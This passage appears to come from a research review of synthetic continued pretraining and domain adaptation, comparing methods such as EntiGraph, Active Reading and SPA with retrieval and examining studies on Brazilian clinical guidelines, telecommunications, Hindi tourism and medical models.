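The study lacks one useful control, a model trained on EntiGraph text about other books. Training on GPT-4's literary analysis might improve a model's answers to questions about a book even if the model learned nothing about that book. The paraphrase experiment partly addresses this possibility, because GPT-4 also wrote the paraphrases, but they contain less analysis than the EntiGraph text.

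### Why the gains slow down

To see how accuracy depends on the amount of text, Yang and colleagues trained models on random samples of the EntiGraph text. Accuracy rose log-linearly, meaning that each doubling of the text added about the same number of points. Going from 200 to 400 million tokens therefore added about as much as going from 50 to 100 million. The trend continued up to the full 455 million tokens.

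The researchers explain the slowdown with a simple mathematical model. It treats knowledge as links between entities, and the documents state some of these links directly. At each step, the generator picks two entities at random and looks for a chain of stated links from the first to the second. If it finds one, it adds a direct link from the first entity to every other entity in the chain. For example, if the documents link A to B and B to C, and the generator picks A and C, it adds a link from A to C.

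Suppose a particular link has a probability q of appearing in each new text. The probability that it has appeared at least once after t texts is:

1 − (1 − q)^t

With q at 1%, this is 63% after 100 texts and 87% after 200. With q at 0.01%, it is only 1% after 100 texts. Links that lie on many chains therefore appear early, and later texts mostly repeat them while adding a few rarer ones. Knowledge grows quickly at first, then slowly, and stops growing once the text contains every link that can be deduced from the documents. In a simulated collection with 100 entities and 3% of the possible links stated, growth stops at roughly 90% of all possible links.

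The resulting curve fits the measured accuracy closely, but this is weak evidence for the explanation. The 2024 version of *Synthetic continued pretraining* acknowledges that its analysis of the slow phase would allow many flattening curves other than a logarithm. The experiment also never reached the predicted ceiling.

More seriously, the mathematical model assumes that training on the original documents teaches every link they state, but in the experiment that training taught Llama nothing measurable. The explanation therefore leaves out the benefit of stating the same fact many times, which may account for much of EntiGraph's effect.

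### Training compared with retrieval

Yang and colleagues compared EntiGraph training with retrieval from the same documents, and also combined the two:

| Model | No passages | Retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B trained on EntiGraph text | 56.2% | 62.6% |

Retrieval alone added 20.9 points and EntiGraph training alone added 16.7, or 80% as much. Combining them added 2.3 points over retrieval alone, about 100 more correct answers, so their benefits overlap heavily but not completely.

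The 80% figure partly reflects how poorly Llama 3 8B used the passages. GPT-4's score rose from 51.3% to 86.1% when it had the whole article, a gain of 34.8 points. Current models are much better at reading long documents than Llama 3 8B, so retrieval probably has a larger advantage with them.

The retrieval system may also have missed some of the necessary passages. Yang and colleagues report that it found the right article for 99.6% of the questions, but they counted an article as found if just one of the top eight passages came from it. Finding the article was easy because both the question and the stored passages included its title and author. The settings they tried allowed at most 16 passages of 1,024 characters each, which together are shorter than a typical article in the collection, so the prompt could include passages from the right article but not the part with the answer.

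Retrieval would be simpler for the freezer manual, because the company could replace an outdated page without retraining the model. Training makes more sense when many questions are about the same stable documents, since the model then doesn't need to process long passages for every question.

### Whether the generator supplies the knowledge

The main objection to EntiGraph is that the trained model may have learned from GPT-4 instead of from the documents. GPT-4 could have added facts it already knew, or invented some.

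Yang and colleagues point out that the trained model scored 56.2%, while GPT-4 scored 51.3% without the documents. GPT-4's prior knowledge therefore cannot be the only source of the gain, but it could still be one.

A better test replaced GPT-4 with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model about as capable as the one being trained. After training on 334 million tokens of EntiGraph text from this weaker generator, Llama 3 8B still scored above GPT-4's 51.3%. Each doubling of the text raised accuracy by as much as it did with GPT-4's text, but accuracy was lower at every size. A strong generator therefore helps but isn't essential. GPT-4 may have helped by interpreting the stories better rather than by adding outside facts.

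Other studies have produced mixed evidence. When Tang and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with the cheaper gpt-oss-120b to write questions and answers about the same collection, accuracy fell from 53.0% to 47.5%. On Lin and colleagues' Wikipedia articles, however, Llama 3.1 8B scored higher after training on text it had generated itself (66.3%) than after training on text from a 70-billion-parameter model (62.3%). The kind of document may explain the difference, since the Wikipedia questions are about plain facts, while many QuALITY questions require interpreting a story.

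Yang and colleagues checked 150 random sentences from the EntiGraph text for invented facts. They judged 53% to be subjective, such as opinions about a theme. The source documents supported 94% of the remaining 70 or so, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points.

The researchers describe the factual sentences as almost always correct, at 94%, but that leaves about one unsupported statement in every 18. Such errors may do little harm in science fiction stories, but in a service manual one could be a wrong temperature or fault code, which training would then repeat. Yang and colleagues expect more errors with harder material such as research papers. They did not assess whether the subjective half of the text was reasonable.

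### Active Reading

EntiGraph prompts the model with the same kind of question about every document. Lin and colleagues' Active Reading method first has the model propose ways to study each document. The model might suggest a timeline for a historical period or a comparison with related ideas for an abstract concept. It then writes training text by applying each suggestion separately.

The researchers compared this with simpler methods on the Wikipedia questions and on FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial filings. Each method that generated text produced about 4 billion words, and they trained Llama 3.1 8B for the same number of steps each time.

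| Training text | Wikipedia questions | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| None, but with the right document in the prompt | 65.9% | 44.4% |

Training with Active Reading nearly matched putting the article in the prompt on the Wikipedia questions, but not on FinanceBench, where many questions require calculation or reasoning. The near match on Wikipedia depends on comparing against a weak model that was given the article. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a stronger model, scored 90.6% with the article in its prompt.

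Lin and colleagues checked whether Active Reading did better because its texts contained more of the answers. They took 100 of the Wikipedia questions and had a language model look for the answers in the generated texts. The question-and-answer texts contained the most answers, and with about 75 texts per document, every method's texts contained the answers to most of the questions, so coverage doesn't explain Active Reading's advantage. The Active Reading texts resembled each other less than paraphrases or question-and-answer texts did. This suggests that variety matters, but the study did not test its effect separately.

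The articles behind the Wikipedia questions make up only about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When the researchers added 16 times as many articles, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. They recovered the loss by adjusting the model more at each training step and mixing in much more general text, even though the model saw the original articles no more often than before. The researchers do not know why general text helped the model recall specific facts.

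They then applied Active Reading to all of Wikipedia, generating 1 trillion tokens. The resulting model, WikiExpert, scored 23.5% on the full SimpleQA test, from which they had taken the Wikipedia questions. The original Llama model scored 7.3%, and DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, scored 24.9%. WikiExpert's score was still far below what the same method achieved on the small collection.

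### A comparison at equal token counts

Lin and colleagues did not test EntiGraph, but Tang and colleagues compared it with Active Reading and their own method, SPA, which applies seven fixed prompts to every document. The prompts ask for key concepts, a mind map, implications, probing questions with answers, a case study, a discussion between two readers, and a teacher's explanation.

The next table gives accuracy when models answer without access to the documents. All methods used 455 million tokens for QuALITY. For MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions that require combining information from several articles, they used 15 million tokens based on 609 articles.

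| Training text | QuALITY, Llama 3 8B | MultiHop-RAG, Llama 3 8B | MultiHop-RAG, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 73.2% | 60.9% |
| EntiGraph | 56.2% | 84.3% | 85.4% |
| Active Reading | 51.8% | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| SPA | 57.0% | 88.4% | 86.6% |

SPA has the highest score in every column, but the QuALITY comparison is uneven. Tang and colleagues copied EntiGraph's score from the original study, which used text generated by GPT-4 Turbo, while the other two methods used text from the weaker gpt-oss-120b. The MultiHop-RAG comparison is fairer because GPT-4o-mini generated the text for every method. On that benchmark, EntiGraph and Active Reading scored about the same, and SPA led EntiGraph by 4.1 points with Llama and 1.2 with Qwen.

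A gap of that size can come from the choice of prompts alone. On the short Wikipedia passages, Tang and colleagues removed prompts from SPA one at a time while keeping the token count constant. Accuracy varied between 85.0% and 88.2%, with no steady trend. The set that worked best on those passages did slightly worse than the full set on QuALITY. The evidence for generating a large amount of varied text is therefore much stronger than for any particular way of generating it.

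SEAL, another method in the study, trains the generator by rewarding texts that improve the trained model's answers. On the short Wikipedia passages it did best with only a few texts per passage, but at 120 million tokens it reached only 74.2%, compared with 86.9% for plain paraphrases. Its texts had become very similar to one another, which shows how a lack of variety can limit the gains.

### Self-generated text for general training

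*Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) extends the idea from a small collection to a model's initial training. The method, called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, finds pairs of related documents in the training text and trains a model to write one from the other. That model then writes new documents for the initial training, without help from a stronger model.

Yang compared this with repeating the same human-written text and with training on 20 times as much distinct human-written text, using equal compute. The self-generated documents provided about 43% of the gain from the extra human text for a model with 3 billion parameters, and about 58% for one with 6 billion. These gains are in general question answering, so they do not show how well a model would learn the contents of a particular manual.

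## Three fields with little text: Brazilian clinical guidelines, telecommunications and Hindi tourism

Domain-adaptive pretraining is continued pretraining on text from one field. *IKnow* (Zhang, Mai and Flek, 2025) traces it to *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which trained BERT-style models further on text from a particular field or task and raised their accuracy on that field or task. Some fields have too little text for this, so developers use language models to write more, as in the EntiGraph experiment. Three studies did so for Brazilian clinical guidelines, telecommunications and tourism in the Indian city of Varanasi.

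### From source documents to training text

Brazil's public health system covers over 200 million people, and its managers must follow official guidelines on diagnosis, treatment and dosage. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026) collected all 178 guidelines and had four language models rewrite them as paraphrases that reorder the information, encyclopedia-style articles, and questions with detailed answers. The researchers then continued pretraining Qwen2.5 14B on this text.

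The researchers reserved 89 of the guidelines for testing. The training text included paraphrases of these 89 and articles about them, but no questions about them. In a final stage, the model practised judging whether statements about the other 89 guidelines were true or false. This stage used GRPO, which makes above-average replies more likely, and rewarded a correct verdict only if the reply contained at least 50 words of reasoning.

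*It's All Training* (2026) describes training a model with about 600 million parameters entirely on generated text, then adapting it to telecommunications. The source text for the adaptation was about 3 million tokens from Wikipedia and 90 million from 3GPP technical standards, which cover mobile networks. The researchers generated new text from each paragraph ten times. This produced about 460 million tokens, roughly five times the source, although they call it a tenfold expansion.

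In *Adapting Small Language Models to Low-Resource Domains*, Majhi and Bhattacharya (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer Hindi questions about short passages on Varanasi. They trained it on 13,092 existing questions and about 37,000 more that two larger models, Phi-4 14B and Llama 3.1 70B, wrote with answers from the same passages. Each question comes with its passage, so the task tests reading more than memory.

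| | Brazilian guidelines | Telecommunications | Hindi tourism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text | 178 guidelines, 5.4 million tokens | 93 million tokens | 5,244 passages with 13,092 questions |
| Generated text | 70 million tokens | 460 million tokens | About 37,000 questions with answers |
| Model | Qwen2.5 14B | Baguettotron 600M | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Test | True-or-false statements; open questions | TeleQnA, multiple choice | Word overlap with the reference answer (ROUGE-L) |
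| Score before | 59.4%; 27.9% | 41.6% | Not reported |
| Score after | 83.9%; 85.4% | 56.7% | 0.922 |
| Strongest baseline | Untrained model with retrieval: 87.9%; 86.7% | None on this test | Fine-tuning on the original questions only: 0.917 |

The score before training is the usual measure of domain shift, but it also depends on the test's difficulty and the model's general ability. The shift is fairly clear in the Brazilian case, where guessing would score 50% on the true-or-false statements and the same model answered only 27.9% of the open questions. The telecommunications score of 41.6% may be due as much to the model's small size as to the unfamiliar subject. The Hindi study gives no score before fine-tuning, so the size of the shift cannot be determined from it.

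Retrieval worked at least as well as training in the Brazilian case. It led by four percentage points on the true-or-false statements, but by only about six questions out of 445 on the open questions, which could be chance. A keyword search raised the untrained model to 90.0% on the true-or-false statements, although it reached only 58.2% on the open questions. Retrieval may have done better partly because it had more text to draw on. The researchers cut long guidelines at 120,000 characters before generating the training text, which removed 38% of the total, while the search apparently covered the complete documents.

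### Learning the field or learning the test

A model can gain points by learning a test's answer format without learning anything about the field. The open questions about Brazilian guidelines give the best evidence that the model learned the subject itself. Training on true-or-false statements alone raised the score on these questions by 1.5 points, while continued pretraining raised it from 27.9% to 86.3%. Without the generated questions, which most resemble the test, paraphrases and articles still raised it to 83.8%.

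The gain on true-or-false statements is harder to interpret. Continued pretraining raised the score by 11.7 points, and GRPO added another 12.8. GRPO used statements about other guidelines, so this stage taught the model no facts from the tested ones. It may have taught the model to reason before answering and reduced its bias towards answering "true". Continued pretraining had led the model to label 58.9% of statements true, although only half were, and the final model labelled 53.0% true. GPT-5.2 wrote all the statements, so the model may also have learned how GPT-5.2 tends to phrase false ones. GRPO without continued pretraining added 4.8 points, so some improvement was possible without training on the guidelines' text.

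Abonizio and colleagues credit much of the gain on open questions to using four generators, because the score was only 66.3% with one. However, the four generators also produced four times as many documents, and in the EntiGraph experiment, more text from a single generator also raised accuracy. The benefit of variety is therefore uncertain without a test of one generator producing the same number of documents as the four.

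In telecommunications, the training text included multiple-choice questions, the same format as TeleQnA. The base model's original training had already included such questions, but more practice with them may still have helped. The model also seems to have learned facts. When it wrote free text about the standards, its factual score, based on how many of its claims the source supported, rose from 21.5% to 38.8%. The researchers report that it became better at expanding acronyms, for which the base model often invented plausible but wrong meanings.

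A third, less conclusive measure used Claude Opus 4.5 to grade answers to 50 telecommunications questions from 0 to 100. The base model scored 27.8, a version trained on text generated from Wikipedia alone scored 58.7, and a version that also learned from the standards scored 67.8. About three quarters of the gain came from Wikipedia, which supplied only 3% of the source text. Basic terminology may matter most for these questions, or the training may mainly have taught the model to write the kind of answer that the judge scores highly. A control model trained on generated questions about another subject would help distinguish between these explanations.

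The Hindi test rewards the form of the answer most directly. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and the reference answer, allowing gaps. It then combines two shares:

ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the length of that series as a share of the model's answer, and R is its length as a share of the reference. One question asks how far a temple pond is from a railway station, and the reference answer, translated into English, is "Bhagirath Kund is 14.1 kilometers away from the station". The answer "14.1 kilometers" is correct but matches only two of the nine reference words, so P is 1, R is 2/9 and the score is 0.36. Fine-tuning on the original questions teaches a model to repeat the question's wording in its answer, which could raise the score a lot even if the model read the passages no better.

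The generated questions added little. They raised ROUGE-L from 0.917 to 0.922 on the public test set but lowered it from 0.897 to 0.892 on the validation set. On a competition's hidden test, training on the original questions and then on generated ones gave an F1 score of 0.576, compared with 0.562 for the original questions alone. This two-step training was worst on the public test set by all three of the paper's measures, although Majhi and Bhattacharya conclude that it was consistently best.

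### How domain training damages other abilities

Training on the Brazilian guidelines made the model worse at other tasks. The next table shows accuracy after continued pretraining, before the GRPO stage. IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions that a program can check, and the other health questions come from Brazilian exams for medical and other health professionals.

| Training | Open guideline questions | Other Brazilian health questions | IFEval |
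|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 67.8% | 79.7% |
| All parameters, one generator | 66.3% | 66.0% | 75.8% |
| All parameters, four generators | 86.3% | 63.3% | 69.3% |
| LoRA, four generators | 77.1% | 60.8% | 65.6% |
| All parameters, four generators, half general text | 80.0% | 65.7% | 69.3% |

The model gained knowledge of these documents but lost 4.5 points on other Brazilian health questions in Portuguese. Domain training can therefore make a model less useful across the wider field. Mixing in general web text reduced that loss but did not help the model follow instructions. The added text was mostly English, so Portuguese text might have reduced the loss further.

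The largest loss was in the model's ability to follow instructions. Zheng and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment showed how much a model's replies depend on training on requests that are marked as requests. Documents contain no such requests, so after enough training on them, the model may treat a question as text to continue.

This may also explain an odd result with retrieval. With keyword search, the model that had undergone continued pretraining on text from four generators scored 73.9% on the true-or-false statements, compared with 90.0% for the model without that pretraining. Abonizio and colleagues suggest that the trained model partly ignored the retrieved passages in favour of what it had memorised. But the same model rose to 94.8% on open questions when given retrieved passages, so it could use them. It more likely had trouble with the true-or-false task itself, such as ending with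 the explicit verdict that the scoring program looked for. After GRPO training on that task, it scored 95.3% with keyword search.

IKnow tries to prevent the damage by turning the documents into requests and replies. A program analyses the grammar of each sentence and creates one of three exercises from it. With the sentence "The compressor restarts after the defrost cycle" from a freezer manual, the model might have to fill in a missing word, or a missing phrase such as "after the defrost cycle". In the third exercise, the model extracts a subject, verb and object from a sentence, or writes the sentence from them. Only the reply counts towards the training loss, as in ordinary instruction tuning, so the model still trains on answering requests while it learns the content.

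Zhang and colleagues tested this on news articles and scientific papers. Training all the parameters of Llama 3.2 3B on ordinary next-token prediction lowered its ROUGE-L score on questions about the news articles from 34.7 to 0.2 out of 100, while the best IKnow exercise raised it to 36.8. Across two models, two training methods and two sets of questions, IKnow exercises beat ordinary training in 19 of 24 comparisons.

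That total doesn't show that ordinary training collapsed in only one of eight results, when the score fell to 0.2. With LoRA, the same model reached 37.2 on the news questions after ordinary training. In that setting, ordinary training beat the IKnow exercises in five of six comparisons. IKnow therefore looks more useful for preventing an occasional collapse than for reliably improving learning. The researchers ran each experiment once, and neither model had more than 3 billion parameters.

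The results for LoRA also differ between the two studies. It prevented the collapse of Llama 3.2 but caused more forgetting than full training in the Brazilian experiment. The studies used different models, amounts of text and learning rates, so a developer cannot assume that LoRA will protect a model's earlier abilities.

### Automating the recipe

*AutoAdapt* (Sinha, Bastos and colleagues, 2026) addresses this sensitivity to settings with a program that chooses between retrieval, fine-tuning and preference training, then picks settings such as the learning rate. Some language-model agents propose a plan based on published recipes, others check it against the user's data and budget, and the program refines the settings in a few trial runs. With the model and training method fixed, AutoAdapt's settings gave 61.3% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, 3.1 points more than standard settings.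 The comparison doesn't include the model before this training, so it can't show how much the training itself helped.

*Domain-Specific Data Synthesis for LLMs via Minimal Sufficient Representation Learning* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents Domino, a method for generating training text when a field is hard to describe in a prompt. Domino learns two sets of vectors from example questions, one common to all the examples and one specific to each. It uses only the common set to generate new questions, which makes them less likely to copy the originals. Training on the generated text raised accuracy by up to 4.63 points over the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The main tests were on programming, a subject with plenty of text, so the benefit for a field with few documents is less certain.

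### Specialised models against general ones

A specialised model may score well because its developers started from a good general model. To isolate the effect of domain training, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared each of seven medical language models with the model it was built from. Most of the medical models had received further training on biomedical research articles from the PubMed database.

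The wording of a prompt can favour one model over another, so the researchers chose the prompt separately for each model. They tried 110 combinations of prompt format and worked examples, and kept the one that scored best on a separate set of questions. They then estimated the uncertainty of each difference in score by resampling the test questions 10,000 times, and counted a win only when the 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

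With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. Only BioMistral 7B won more often than it lost both with and without examples, and its scores were fairly low. The researchers suggest that the general models already had strong medical knowledge, partly because their original training text often included PubMed.

They also showed how a less careful comparison could give the opposite impression. Without worked examples, the medical models won 9.4% of the fair comparisons. When the researchers chose the prompt to suit only the medical model and counted any higher score as a win, the figure rose to 70.5%. The looser scoring rule explains some of that rise, since two equally good models would each win about half the time if ties were impossible. Some of the tests were small, so a tie in the fair comparison does not prove that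 two models are equal. But with worked examples, the medical models lost three times as often as they won, which small tests cannot easily explain.

*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), an extended study, tested ten medical models and added questions about real clinical notes. With worked examples, the medical models won 26.7% of the comparisons on notes and lost 56.7%. The researchers also fine-tuned both models in each pair on the same questions. Starting from the medical version raised accuracy on medical knowledge questions by an average of 1.6%, but did not improve accuracy on clinical notes overall.

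Without worked examples, two medical versions of Llama 2 70B did much better on the notes than the original, winning 75% and 87.5% of their comparisons. Their training had included conversations, while the original had no instruction tuning and often could not answer in a suitable format. When worked examples showed the format, the version that had won 87.5% won none. Jeong and colleagues therefore warn that the gains without examples may be overestimated.

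These models date from 2023 and 2024, and general models have improved greatly since. The Brazilian study compares its specialised model with general models from early 2026:

| Model, without the guidelines in the prompt | True-or-false statements | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised Qwen2.5 14B | 83.9% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 78.5% | 78.2% |
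| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.6% | 70.3% |

The small model outscored much larger ones, but it had been trained on the guidelines and the true-or-false format, while the general models were tested without passages from the guidelines. Google's AI Overview scored 70.5% and 77.3% on the questions it answered, but it searches the whole web instead of a collection of relevant documents. On the open questions, retrieval from the guidelines raised the score of the Qwen model without specialised training from 27.9% to 86.7%. A stronger general model given the same passages would very likely beat the specialised model without retrieval.

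Supporters of specialised models can reply that a hospital may be unable to use the largest ones. Jeong and colleagues cite the cost of commercial services, patient privacy and the lack of transparency as reasons for wanting cheaper open models. Another reason to specialise is that a model trained mainly on English medical literature may not know the dose that a Brazilian guideline requires. The telecommunications model is small enough to run on modest hardware, but it still gets more than four in ten TeleQnA questions wrong.

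Cost and privacy are good reasons to use a small model, but not to train it on the domain. The untrained Qwen model is just as private, and with retrieval it answered about as well as the trained one did from memory. A better reason for training is that it improved results even with retrieval. With passages found by embeddings, the fully trained model scored 94.0% on the true-or-false statements and 93.3% on the open questions, making about half as many errors as the untrained model with the same passages. In the EntiGraph experiment, training added only 2.3 points over retrieval alone.

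On the open questions, continued pretraining must account for most of this benefit, because the model scored 94.8% with retrieval even before GRPO. The cause is less clear on the true-or-false statements, because Abonizio and colleagues did not test retrieval with a model that had been trained on the task but had no continued pretraining. Such a model might do nearly as well with much less training compute.
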